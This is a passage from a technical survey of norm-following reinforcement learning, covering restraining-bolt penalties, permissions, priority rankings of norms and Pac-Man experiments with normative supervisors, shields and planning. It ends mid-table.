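De Giacomo and colleagues' framework allows another solution, which Neufeld and colleagues do not discuss. A formula can include the fact "done", so that the agent receives the reward only when the game ends. The merchant then gains nothing by delaying, and a single final reward of more than about 194 would make it obey on this map. However, a merchant that had cut down one tree would have lost the reward permanently, so it would have no reason to spare the next.

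### Penalising violations

Neufeld and colleagues reverse the bolt by attaching a penalty to the violation specification. For the ban on cutting wood, this is F (at_tree ∧ extract), which becomes true only when the merchant cuts wood. On the small map, obeying is now worth 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰, or about 75.4, whatever the penalty is. Stalling is worth about −10.3. The penalty must still exceed 103.14 for obeying to be better than disobeying, but it no longer has an upper limit.

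Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 proposed defining "obligatory" without a special deontic operator. For Anderson, "it is obligatory that p" means that, necessarily, if p is false, a sanction follows. Neufeld and colleagues replace this single sanction with a separate number for each norm.

A numerical penalty can distinguish a requirement from a habit, which an LTL formula alone cannot do. If everyone in two towns locks their doors at night but only one town requires it, only that town would attach a penalty to an unlocked door.

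Neufeld and colleagues give violation specifications for three kinds of obligation:

| Obligation | Violation specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: a whenever b | F (b ∧ ¬a) | F (night ∧ ¬locked) |
| Maintenance: once b occurs, a until the deadline d | F (b ∧ (¬d U ¬a)) | F (ride_starts ∧ (¬ride_ends U ¬helmet)) |
| Achievement: once b occurs, a at least once before the deadline d | F (b ∧ (¬a U d)) | F (borrowed ∧ (¬returned U noon)) |

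The helmet formula becomes true if the cyclist is bareheaded at some step and the ride has not ended before then. The car formula becomes true if noon arrives and the borrower has not returned the car at an earlier step. A car returned at the step when noon arrives is therefore late.

Each of these formulas becomes true at a definite step, so the agent receives the penalty at the moment of the violation. This scheme does not work for duties without a deadline. The shopping duty is G (asked → F shopping), and its negation is F (asked ∧ G ¬shopping). The bolt checks the trace after every step, and on a finite trace "never shopping" only means "no shopping so far". A spouse who could not go shopping at the moment of the request would therefore be in breach at once.

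#### Repeated violations

Once a formula that begins with F is true of a trace, it remains true however the trace continues. Its automaton would stay in a final state, and the agent would keep receiving penalties after it had stopped breaking the norm. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For immediate and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state.

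For maintenance obligations, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force. A cyclist who rides without a helmet for three steps receives three penalties. If the automaton returned to its initial state, it would no longer record that a ride was under way, and the cyclist could leave the helmet off for the rest of the ride and receive only one penalty.

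A borrower who misses the noon deadline receives only one penalty, however late the car is. A designer who still wants a late car returned has to add a contrary-to-duty obligation.

An automaton that resets no longer tracks whether its original formula is true, so the proof that optimal policies carry over does not apply to it directly. A follow-up by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, builds the resets into the transitions of the extended MDP and analyses that MDP itself. For each norm, the agent then minimises the expected number of violations, with later ones discounted.

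#### Permissions

A permission in this system is a reward that cancels a penalty. Suppose cutting wood carries a penalty of 100, but a merchant who has no wood may cut some. The designer adds the formula F (at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood) with a reward of 100. A merchant who cuts a first load of wood receives −100 and +100 at the same step, for a total of zero. It cannot collect the reward without incurring the penalty, so it has no incentive to cut wood just for the reward.

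This works as long as only one permission applies at a time. If a second permission allowed anyone to cut wood in winter, a merchant without wood who cut down a tree in winter would receive one penalty of 100 and two rewards of 100. That is a net reward of 100 for something that each permission only allows. A designer can prevent this by combining both exceptions in a single formula with "or", but then has to know how the permissions overlap.

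### The three case studies

The full game has a larger map with several trees and rocks and more than one dangerous area between the merchant's home and the market. During an attack, the merchant can fight, try in vain to escape, or negotiate by unloading its goods. It loses points for unloading anywhere except at the market. The merchant learns by Q-learning, storing an estimate of future rewards for every combination of state and action and correcting the estimates as it plays. Without norms, the merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights the bandits.

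Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant for 5,000 games under each of three sets of norms:

| Set of norms | Formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | F at_danger | −5 |
| | F (at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | −120 |
| Environmentally friendly | F (at_tree ∧ extract) | −100 |
| | F (at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood) | +100 |
| Early | F (at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)) | −50 |

The pacifist norms require the merchant to avoid dangerous areas, but to hand over its goods if bandits attack. A single formula could not preserve both norms. Neufeld and colleagues forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, which took it through one dangerous area, where it unloaded its goods. When it later had a choice, it avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through that area offered more resources.

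Separate penalties preserve the contrary-to-duty obligation because they add up. The merchant receives no penalty for staying out of a dangerous area, a penalty of 5 for entering and unloading, and a penalty of 125 for entering and fighting, for the first step of the attack. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the resets, the merchant would have entered the second dangerous area, since the first violation would already have exposed it to the penalty from then on.

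The environmentally friendly merchant cut wood once and left the other trees standing. The early merchant had to visit the market before sunset, so it took a shorter, less profitable route.

Each penalty has to outweigh what the merchant would gain by breaking the norm, so penalties of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for fighting do not mean that fighting is 24 times as bad. The merchant loses relatively little by avoiding the second area, but handing over its goods means giving up everything it has collected. In a follow-up, the same researchers compute the lowest sufficient penalties, which are 2.9 for entering a dangerous area, 67.7 for failing to unload and 88.1 for cutting wood. If the bandits' victims carried more valuable goods, the penalty for fighting would have to rise, even though fighting would be no worse than before.

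Penalties also give the merchant a reason to stall, though a different one than rewards for compliance do. In the follow-up, a merchant whose only norm is to avoid dangerous areas circles near its home until time runs out, because every route to the market leads through such an area. This is right if the ban matters more than trade. Because a merchant can avoid violations this way, the test of the contrary-to-duty obligation required one that could not stay at home.

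The case studies show that one learning method can handle an exception, a deadline and a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is more than the single-formula methods could do. They are weak evidence of the method's reliability, because Neufeld and colleagues illustrate each set of norms with only one route on one map and found the penalties by trial and error. They also made every escape attempt fail, which removed the only element of chance they describe. The exact penalties seem to matter little, at least on this map, since Neufeld and colleagues repeated the merchant experiments in 2026 with an automatic search for penalties and got different values but the same behaviour.

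### An "ought" with a price

In Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, other rewards can never override the norms. A restraining bolt instead adds profits and penalties together, so a large enough profit can outweigh any fixed penalty.

On the small map, this can easily happen when the price of wood or the position of the tree changes, although neither is part of the norm. While wood sells for 100 points, a penalty of 110 keeps the merchant from cutting any. If the price doubles, the penalty has to be above 50 + 200γ⁶, or about 156, and a merchant facing a penalty of 110 starts cutting. If the merchant passes the tree one step before the market instead of six, the sale of the wood is discounted less, and the penalty has to be above 140 even at the original price.

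An observer who watches the merchant only while wood is cheap cannot tell whether it would spare the tree however high the price of wood rose. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that ethical appraisal must consider counterfactuals as well as models of behaviour. A designer can test the relevant counterfactual here, what the merchant would do if wood were worth more, by raising the price in the simulator.

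More fundamentally, representing violations only as penalties removes the distinction between a fine and a fee. A driver who pays 50 euros for a parking space has done nothing wrong, while one who pays a 50-euro fine for blocking a fire exit has. Both lose the same amount of money, and a reward-maximising agent has no other way to tell the two cases apart. Anderson's definition has a similar gap, because it works only if "sanction" already means a consequence of wrongdoing and not just any unwelcome consequence.

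Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make a related point about reinforcement learning in general. A reward cannot by itself represent an action as right or wrong, because rewards come in degrees and right and wrong do not. It is closer to a reason for or against the action. In such a system, an action can count as right only if it belongs to the optimal policy. By that standard, a merchant who cuts down a tree because the price of wood has doubled acts rightly.

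Knoks and Slavkovik criticise an earlier system that taught the game character Pac-Man not to eat ghosts by mixing moral penalties with ordinary game rewards, which left no boundary between acting morally and acting in one's own interest. They do not discuss the merchant, but the objection applies to its decisions, which depend only on the total of rewards and penalties. It applies less to the bolt as a whole, because the formulas remain separate from the agent's own rewards. Whenever the merchant cuts down a tree illegally, an automaton reaches a final state, even if the wood was worth the penalty. An auditor can therefore count the merchant's violations and see which norms it broke.

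The merchant itself cannot use this record. Scheutz and Little object in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained by reinforcement learning never form an idea of the norms behind their rewards, so they cannot reason with norms or cite them to justify their actions. A separate program in a restraining bolt could at least report which formula an action violated. Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot can explain why it did not act differently, but explaining this for the merchant would require a model of the environment.

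Scheutz and Little also point out that agents of this kind typically violate norms while they learn. The merchant has to cut wood to discover that cutting it carries a penalty. Such violations are harmless in a computer game, but a robot with a restraining bolt should do most of its learning in a simulator.

Penalties also have advantages. They avoid normative deadlock, since the agent can always violate a norm and take the penalty, and they give the agent a reason to choose the least serious violation. A designer can make a norm practically unbreakable by setting its penalty higher than any profit the agent could make. This is easy on the merchant's map, because there are only so many things to sell. It is harder if every useful action carries a small risk of violating the norm, since an enormous penalty multiplied by a small probability can still outweigh everything the agent might achieve.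 Making all penalties enormous also doesn't help when two norms conflict, because the agent's choice then depends on the ratio between the two penalties.

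## Computing penalties from a ranking of norms

The merchant's first penalties came from trial and error. Most designers could say which of two norms matters more, but few could say offhand whether the penalty for fighting bandits should be 70 points or 120. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues ask the designer only to rank the norms, and they compute the penalties from that ranking. The ranking is lexicographic, which means that a lower norm matters only when choosing between policies that do equally well on every higher norm.

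### One objective for each norm

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step instead of a single number. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) had already treated obedience to a whole set of norms as a second objective beside the agent's task. Neufeld and colleagues give every norm its own objective, with a reward of −1 when the agent violates that norm and 0 otherwise, and make the merchant's income another objective. The agent keeps a separate table of expected future rewards for each objective and picks the action with the highest weighted sum, where income has weight 1 and each norm's weight is its penalty. This sum is the same reward that the restraining bolt gave, but a designer can now see how a policy does on each norm separately.

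Weighted sums cannot produce every compromise. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, illustrate this with guinea pigs in a maze that has food in four places. Written as (hay, carrot), the places offer (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). An animal that cares mostly about hay chooses (1, 0), one that cares mostly about carrot chooses (0, 1), and the others choose (0.6, 0.6). No guinea pig chooses (0.7, 0.4), whatever weights it gives the two foods. That place comes closest to being chosen when hay has a weight of 0.6 and carrot 0.4, but it is then worth 0.58, while (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) are both worth 0.6.

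In a finite MDP, some set of penalties always reproduces the policy that a ranking selects. There are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so the nonzero differences between their violation counts cannot be arbitrarily small. A designer could therefore make the penalty for the lowest-ranked norm large enough to outweigh any possible income, then make the penalty for the next norm large enough to outweigh everything below it, and so on up the ranking.

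### What the theorems guarantee

For each norm i and state s, let Cᵢ(s) be the expected discounted number of violations from s onwards:

Cᵢ(s) = E[v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …],

where vₜ is 1 if the agent violates norm i at step t and 0 otherwise. A policy is maximally compliant if it makes every Cᵢ(s) as small as any policy could, for all norms and all states at once.

A policy that is best for all the norms exists if every state has at least one action that is best for all of them. Choosing such an action in every state gives this policy, because a policy that always takes actions that are best for a norm is best for that norm. The condition fails in a dilemma, for example when the merchant can reach the market before sunset only by entering a dangerous area.

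For dilemmas, Neufeld and colleagues define a prioritised compliance policy. They first keep the policies that minimise C₁, the violations of the top-ranked norm, in every state. Among these, they keep the ones that minimise C₂, and they continue down the ranking. At least one policy always remains, because minimising C₁ amounts to deleting, in each state, the actions that are not best for the top norm. This leaves a smaller MDP in which every state still has an action, so there is again a policy that is best for the next norm.

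A further theorem shows that, with the penalties the algorithm computes, every policy that maximises the weighted sum is a prioritised compliance policy. An agent can therefore use ordinary Q-learning to find the policy with the highest income among those that obey the ranking.

Because the guarantee concerns discounted violations, it can favour delay. Suppose the merchant must cross a dangerous area once and has time to spare before sunset. Under the policy with the lowest discounted count, the merchant waits near home and crosses at the last possible moment. Every norm ranks above income, so no amount of lost trade can justify leaving earlier.

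### From a ranking to numbers

Neufeld and colleagues look for the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. They adapt a method that Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar developed in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. It has three steps:

1. Find all policies that are optimal for some choice of penalties.
2. Pick out the one that the ranking prefers.
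3. Find the smallest penalties that make this policy better than all the others.

The first step uses Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration. Instead of one number for each state and action, it stores a set of lists, one for each way of continuing that is optimal under some weights, and updates the set by

Q(s, a) ← E[r(s, a) + γ · hull(all lists in Q(s′, a′), for every action a′)].

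Here r(s, a) is the list of immediate rewards, s′ is the next state, and "hull" discards every list that no choice of weights makes best, such as (0.7, 0.4) in the maze. Neufeld and colleagues save some computation by considering only positive penalties and an income weight of 1.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give an example with a single unknown weight w. An agent on its way to a goal finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish at a neighbour, push it aside harmlessly or take it to a bin. Each policy has a value for the agent's own goal and an ethical value, which is negative for hitting the neighbour and positive for using the bin:

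| Policy | Own goal | Ethical value | Optimal if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it at the neighbour | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| Push it aside | 2.27 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Pushing the rubbish aside beats throwing it when 2.27 > 4.67 − 10w, and using the bin beats pushing it aside when 0.59 + 2.4w > 2.27. Any weight w above 0.7, such as 0.71, satisfies both conditions, so the agent uses the bin.

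With several norms there are several unknowns, and the last step becomes a linear program. If π* is the policy that the ranking prefers, the program is:

minimize r₁ + … + r_N, subject to rᵢ > 0 and

income(π*) − Σ rᵢCᵢ(π*) ≥ income(π) − Σ rᵢCᵢ(π) + ε for every other policy π from the first step.

The small number ε prevents ties. In principle the constraints have to hold in every state, but Neufeld and colleagues impose them only in states where the agent can start, which for the merchant is the home square. The penalties may therefore be too low if the merchant starts elsewhere on the map.

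### Why a higher rank can need a smaller penalty

In the main experiment, the merchant's top-ranked norm is to reach the market before sunset, and its lower-ranked norm is to stay out of dangerous areas. The computed penalties are 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. After 10,000 training games, the merchant enters the dangerous area that blocks its way to the market, because it would otherwise miss the deadline. It avoids a second dangerous area, although the route through it offers more resources.

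The less important norm has almost four times the penalty. A simplified version of the game, with invented incomes and no discounting, shows how this can happen:

| Policy | Deadlines missed | Dangerous areas entered | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter one dangerous area | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Enter both | 0 | 2 | 105 |

Under the ranking, the merchant should enter only one dangerous area. Entering the other as well would earn another 55 points, so the penalty for danger must be above 55. If it is 56, the trip through one area is worth 50 − 56 = −6, and a penalty of 7 for missing the deadline is enough to make staying at home worse than that. The deadline penalty can be small because the merchant wants to go to the market anyway, whereas the danger penalty has to outweigh what the merchant would gain by breaking the ban.

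Each penalty is therefore only as large as it must be, given the agent's income and the other penalties, to make the agent behave as the ranking requires. The ban on dangerous areas has a penalty of 57.5 when paired with the deadline, but only 2.9 when paired with the contrary-to-duty obligation to hand over the goods if bandits attack. A merchant that has to hand over its goods gains little from entering a dangerous area, so the ban needs only a small penalty.

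This also makes the penalties fragile. A designer might double both penalties in the simplified game to leave a safety margin. The trip through one area would be worth 50 − 112 = −62 and staying at home −14, so the merchant would stay at home and miss the deadline, contrary to the ranking. Someone also has to revise the penalties when prices change, as with hand-picked penalties, even though the ranking stays the same.

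Every norm in this scheme also ranks above income. This suits a ban on violence better than a rule of courtesy, which few people would want to follow if it meant never getting to work. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) includes the agent's own objective among the values that a designer can order. The paper's simulated autonomous vehicle behaves differently depending on the order of safety, achievement (the vehicle's own objective) and comfort.

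### The cost of the computation

Computing the two penalties for the deadline and the ban took about two and a half hours on one processor core of a server, with up to 256 GB of memory, which is a lot for two norms and a small map. The penalties for the other sets of norms were easy to compute on a laptop.

Most of the computation goes into finding the set of policies that are each optimal for some choice of penalties. In the worst case, this set contains every deterministic policy, so with four actions and ten states there could be 4¹⁰, or about a million. Each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states, which is the exponent in this count. Barrett and Narayanan expect the additional work to be manageable with about five objectives or fewer, which would allow four norms besides the agent's income. The merchant had three objectives.

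Convex hull value iteration also needs the transition probabilities. The merchant can learn through Q-learning without a model of its environment, but the designer needs one to compute the penalties. That computation already identifies the policy that the merchant is supposed to learn. Training the merchant with penalties still makes sense if the designer of the environment and the builder of the agent are different people, or if a learned approximation replaces the exact computation. Barrett and Narayanan suggest that their technique also works with methods that learn values from experience, as long as these methods can learn about one policy while following another.

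Another option is to do without penalties. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues present algorithms that maximise one reward, then maximise the next without reducing the first, and so on. They prove that these algorithms converge to policies that are optimal for the ranking.

### Switching norms on and off

Because each norm has its own table of expected violations, a designer can suspend a norm after training by leaving its table out of the sum. The other penalties may then need adjusting, which requires solving the linear program again but not recomputing the convex hull.

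Neufeld and colleagues demonstrate this with the ban on cutting wood, which has an exception for a merchant who has none. This permission now takes effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passes the first tree without cutting it, cuts wood from another once the permission is in effect, and then leaves the remaining trees alone.

The theorems do not extend to a policy that results from such a switch. The tables record what the merchant can expect if it continues with the policy it has learned. If that policy never cuts wood, the income table includes no income from walking towards a distant tree, because the merchant would not cut it on arrival. After the ban ends, the merchant would cut the trees on its way but might not make a detour that would now be profitable. The complete set of policies from convex hull value iteration avoids this problem. Barrett and Narayanan point out that an agent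 that has stored this set can change its weights at any time and still act optimally without further learning.

### Rankings in planning and in endless tasks

Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, build the ranking into the formula. Their language adds two connectives to LTLf: "A, or failing that B", and "A and B, with A more important". They apply it to goals, not norms, but the first connective suits contrary-to-duty obligations. If there are n ways to satisfy a formula, a trace that satisfies it in the best way has a dissatisfaction score of 1/(n + 1), the next best 2/(n + 1), and so on, and a trace that satisfies none has a score of 1. The formula "nobody kills, or failing that, every killing is gentle" therefore gives 1/3 to a trace without a killing, 2/3 to one with only gentle killings, and 1 to one with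 a brutal killing. A plain formula cannot distinguish all three.

The planner minimises the expected score, so it may risk violating a more important norm to satisfy a less important one. Suppose that a borrower ought to return a car by noon, or failing that by evening. Less importantly, the tank ought to be full, or failing that half full. The four combinations score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, from best to worst. Driving straight back with half a tank certainly meets the noon deadline and scores 0.4. Stopping for petrol fills the tank but carries a 30 per cent risk of arriving in the evening, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. The planner therefore stops for petrol, whereas a prioritised compliance policy would never risk the deadline for a full tank.

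If the less important part of a formula is impossible, the whole formula scores 1 regardless of the more important part. In one of Li and colleagues' grids, a new obstacle makes the lower-ranked task impossible from one corner, so a robot that starts there has no incentive to pursue the higher-ranked task either. A designer can avoid this by adding "or failing that, anything" to the lower-ranked part. Because the scores are fixed in advance, the planner takes at most 0.1 seconds for any of the 8 × 8 grids.

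In *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) rank objectives for tasks that never end, including everything that LTL can express. Their agent learns without a model, maximising the probability of satisfying the top objective, then the probability of satisfying the next, and so on. Higher-ranked objectives always have larger weights. If p is the smallest difference that changing the policy can make to any objective's probability, each weight must be at least 1 + 1/p times the one below. Because p is unknown during learning, Hahn and colleagues set the factor by hand in their experiments, usually to 10 or 20. A factor of 10 is certain to be enough only if p is at least 1/9. No run took more than four minutes or 1 GB of memory, even with hundreds of thousands of states, but the runs did not include a search for the smallest sufficient weights.

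In one example from Hahn and colleagues, a robot has to patrol two places forever, stay out of danger and visit a charging station at some point. If patrolling ranks highest, the robot patrols with probability 1 and stays out of danger with probability 0.75. If safety ranks highest, it always stays out of danger but patrols with probability only 0.5. With patrolling first and safety second, the robot heads for the charging station only after it has entered danger. The route there is risky, but safety is a single requirement on the whole run, so once the robot has violated it, entering danger again makes the result no worse. The merchant's automata reset after every violation, so the merchant would still have a reason to avoid danger.

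## Pac-Man under orders not to eat ghosts

Most systems for norm-following agents have their own test environment, which makes them hard to compare. The main exception is the arcade game Pac-Man, which researchers have used since 2018 to test several quite different ways of imposing the same norm, that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. The maze is also far too large for the table of values that the merchant used to learn.

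### The game and the norms

Pac-Man moves through a maze one cell at a time, losing 1 point per step and earning 10 for each food pellet. Eating the last pellet wins the game and earns 500 points. Two ghosts wander the maze, and if Pac-Man collides with one, the game ends and he loses 500 points. The maze also contains two power pellets. After Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts are "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. An eaten ghost returns unscared, so Pac-Man can eat at most four per game, for a total of 800 points. Eating ghosts isn't immoral, but the ban on it stands in for any norm that forbids something profitable.

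A Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts is "vegan". In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues added three more norms and wrote all four as LTLf formulas, where "eat" means eating either ghost:

| Norm | Formula |
|---|---|
| Vegan: eat no ghost | F eat |
| Permission: the blue ghost is allowed | F eat_blue |
| Hungry: eat a ghost before reaching 100 points | F (score_0 ∧ (¬eat U score_100)) |
| Penalty: after eating a ghost, give up a turn | F (eat ∧ ¬stop) |

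The permission is an exception to the ban, and the other three formulas describe violations. The vegan and hungry norms conflict, and the hungry norm ranks higher, so Pac-Man does best by eating exactly one ghost, early on. If Pac-Man is allowed to eat the blue ghost, the conflict disappears. The penalty norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

A "vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat one of the two ghosts. The blue ghost is forbidden in the earlier papers but allowed in the later ones.

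### Learning the ban from examples

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) gave their program 100 demonstrations of Pac-Man games in which the player avoided eating ghosts, rather than an explicit rule. The program inferred rewards that would explain such play, including a large penalty for eating ghosts, and trained a policy on them. Over 100 games, this policy averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and 1,269 points per game, out of a possible 1,370 points without eating ghosts.

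A second policy learned to maximise the ordinary score, and a program called an orchestrator learned which of the two to use at each step. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the constraint counts. Pac-Man ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none from 0.22 on. At moderate values, the orchestrator used the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the score-maximising one otherwise. An observer can see which policy is in use at every step, but not why it selects a particular move.

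Noothigattu and colleagues generated the demonstrations with an artificial agent rather than collecting them from people. The agent lost 1,000 points for each ghost it ate, and they made 3 per cent of its moves random to imitate human error. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a penalty somebody has already written down. They leave to future work the harder question of whether it could recover a norm from people who disagree about what the norm requires.

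### A supervisor that checks every move

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, an agent first learns to play without any norms. A separate program, the normative supervisor, then removes forbidden moves from its options at every step, and the agent picks the best of the rest. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic rather than temporal logic. Its rules are of three kinds. Strict rules hold without exception, and defeasible rules hold unless something defeats them. Defeaters establish nothing themselves and only block defeasible rules, which makes them suitable for permissions.

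A red-light example shows how defeasible rules and defeaters interact. "At a red light, do not proceed" is a defeasible rule, and "a safe right turn may proceed" is a defeater. To prove that proceeding is forbidden, the theorem prover first looks for a rule that forbids it and whose condition holds. It then checks that every opposing rule either does not apply or has a stronger rule overriding it. No rule opposes the prohibition for a driver going straight, so the proof succeeds. If the driver is making a safe right turn, the defeater applies and no stronger rule overrides it, so the proof fails and the driver may proceed.

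Pac-Man can only go north, south, east or west, or stop, so the supervisor needs constitutive norms that specify when a move counts as eating a ghost. For example, going north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within one cell of where Pac-Man would end up. This rule is deliberately cautious, because the ghost may well move away.

If every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It treats each move in turn as obligatory, subtracts the number of rules that are then defeated from the number that apply, and recommends the moves with the highest score. This avoids normative deadlock, but the score does not reflect how serious a violation is, and it can change if a designer splits one norm into two rules.

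Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tested the supervisor over 1,000 games in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. An agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate an average of 1.74 per game without supervision and 0.043 with it, and won 91 per cent of its games either way. In the first test, over only 100 games, a supervised ghost hunter had eaten none, so small differences between methods in such short tests mean little.

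The supervisor also records the situation in which each violation occurs. Neufeld and colleagues used these records and a proof to show that a vegan Pac-Man lacks a permissible move in only two kinds of position: between two scared ghosts with no third way out, or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the entrance. Even stopping is risky there, because the ghost may walk into Pac-Man. The records also revealed a problem in a vegetarian game. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment, the game makes the ghost scared and then lets Pac-Man eat it. The supervisor allows the move because the ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks.

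Contrary-to-duty obligations are easy to add. Under the rule "if you eat a ghost, do so standing still", the supervisor's advice to a trapped Pac-Man narrowed to a single move, "stop". Combining the norms into a single LTL formula would have lost this second norm.

### Supervisors and shields

A shield also blocks an agent's actions, but it enforces an LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* describes how a program constructs the shield from the formula and a simplified model of the environment, and how the shield then keeps the agent out of unsafe states. For vegan Pac-Man, the formula would be G ¬eat.

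This construction happens before the agent starts, so a shield can account for dangers several steps away. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it will let Pac-Man enter a corridor with a scared ghost at each end if neither is yet within reach. A shield that guaranteed G ¬eat would have to prevent this, because Pac-Man has no safe move once trapped. However, the supervisor needs no model of how the ghosts move, and a designer can change its norms in the middle of a game, whereas a new formula requires a new shield. The supervisor can also still guide Pac-Man after a violation, when G ¬eat is false whatever Pac-Man does next.

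Avoiding traps in advance can make Pac-Man win less often. Neufeld and colleagues tried a "cautious" norm that forbade Pac-Man to touch the power pellets, so that no ghost would ever be scared. Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 14 per cent of its games, although it does not need the power pellets to win. One reason is that the agent had learned to play without the norm. When the supervisor blocked its preferred move, its second choice was sometimes to stop, and it stood next to the power pellet until a ghost caught it. Pac-Man also obeyed an "over-cautious" norm, which barred it from whole regions around the power pellets, including the food in them, but it lost every game.

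Supervision also leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. Another set of norms allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost once it had been trapped into eating one. The number of ghosts it ate rose to 97 in 1,000 games, and 55 of those ghosts were eaten in violation of the norms. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the extra points affected what the agent learned, so it got into more situations where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. They concluded that norms should also influence training.

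*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* has the theorem prover check each move during training and penalise the forbidden ones. In a simplified Pac-Man game, two learning methods, one using a weighted sum and the other a ranking, produced the same policy. Schiehl (2023) found that agents trained with a strict ranking kept the norms and won most of their games in a simplified version, but did less well in a larger, more complex one. The supervisor's latest successor, described in *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026), can block moves, penalise them or do both, and it also explains its decisions.

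### Planning a few moves ahead

*ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) also starts with an agent trained without the norm. Its method is meant for norms that emerge after training, when retraining would take too long. The program computes a "policy fix", a plan for the next k steps that avoids violations and otherwise stays as close as possible to what the agent prefers.

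The planning problem is written in answer-set programming, a language in which one states rules and constraints and a solver searches for solutions. The program does not use temporal logic either; it numbers the time steps. Some constraints are weak, meaning that a plan may break them but incurs a penalty for doing so. Because the ghosts move unpredictably, a plan might avoid eating one over the next k steps only by luck. The program therefore checks whether any possible movement of the ghosts in those steps would lead to a violation, and it minimises the damage in the worst case.

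The supervisor corresponds to k = 1. Looking further ahead helped most in a simpler game, in which a gardener crosses a large grid and ought not to trample plants. Without the norm, the gardener destroyed 11.2 plants per crossing. Planning one step ahead reduced this to 6.0, and planning six steps ahead with a wider view reduced it to 2.7. In Pac-Man's standard maze, planning one step ahead reduced the number of ghosts eaten per game from 1.65 to 0.02. Planning four steps ahead left that number unchanged but raised the share of games won from 91 to 95 per cent. In a larger maze with four ghosts, planning six steps ahead instead of one reduced the ghosts eaten from 0.09 to 0.03 and raised the wins from 78 to 88 per cent. The average planning time stayed within 54 milliseconds.

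*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) brought policy fixes into deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces a table of values. Both versions need a model of the game and handle only norms that apply at every step. They can express "eat no ghost" but not "eat one before reaching 100 points".

### Penalties and neural networks

The 2026 system learns from penalties for LTLf violations, as the merchant did with a restraining bolt. Neufeld and colleagues use a maze with 55 food pellets, each either present or absent, so the pellets alone have 2⁵⁵ possible combinations, or about 36 quadrillion. The researchers therefore use neural networks, which can estimate values for states that the agent has never visited.

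The experiments compare two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward of each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly adjusts the probabilities of the actions and limits how much they change in one update. The network receives the current state of each norm's automaton and 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts.

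Neufeld and colleagues search for good penalties in this maze because computing the smallest sufficient ones from a ranking, as for the merchant, is not feasible. For each set of norms, they try 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, train five agents with each, and rate the results. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so the search for one of the harder sets takes about 2,500 hours of computing. The final results are averages over 20 newly trained agents, each playing 10,000 games.

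With no norms, the DQN agents ate 3.7 ghosts per game, close to the maximum of four, and scored 1,490 points. With the vegan norm, they ate fewer than 0.01 and scored 869. The ghosts had been worth about 740 points, but the score fell by only 621, partly because the vegan agents won more often, in 93 per cent of games instead of 84.

The PPO agents ate even fewer ghosts under the vegan norm, but they made less use of the permission to eat the blue ghost. They ate it only 0.7 times per game when it was allowed, compared with 1.9 times for the DQN agents, and this lowered their scores by about 250 points. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart. Violation counts don't capture this excessive caution, because an agent can't violate a permission.

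### One ghost, and no more

The conflicting norms separated the two algorithms much more clearly:

| Norms | Algorithm | Hungry norm broken | Forbidden ghosts per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% of games | 3.71 | 84% |
| None | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% |
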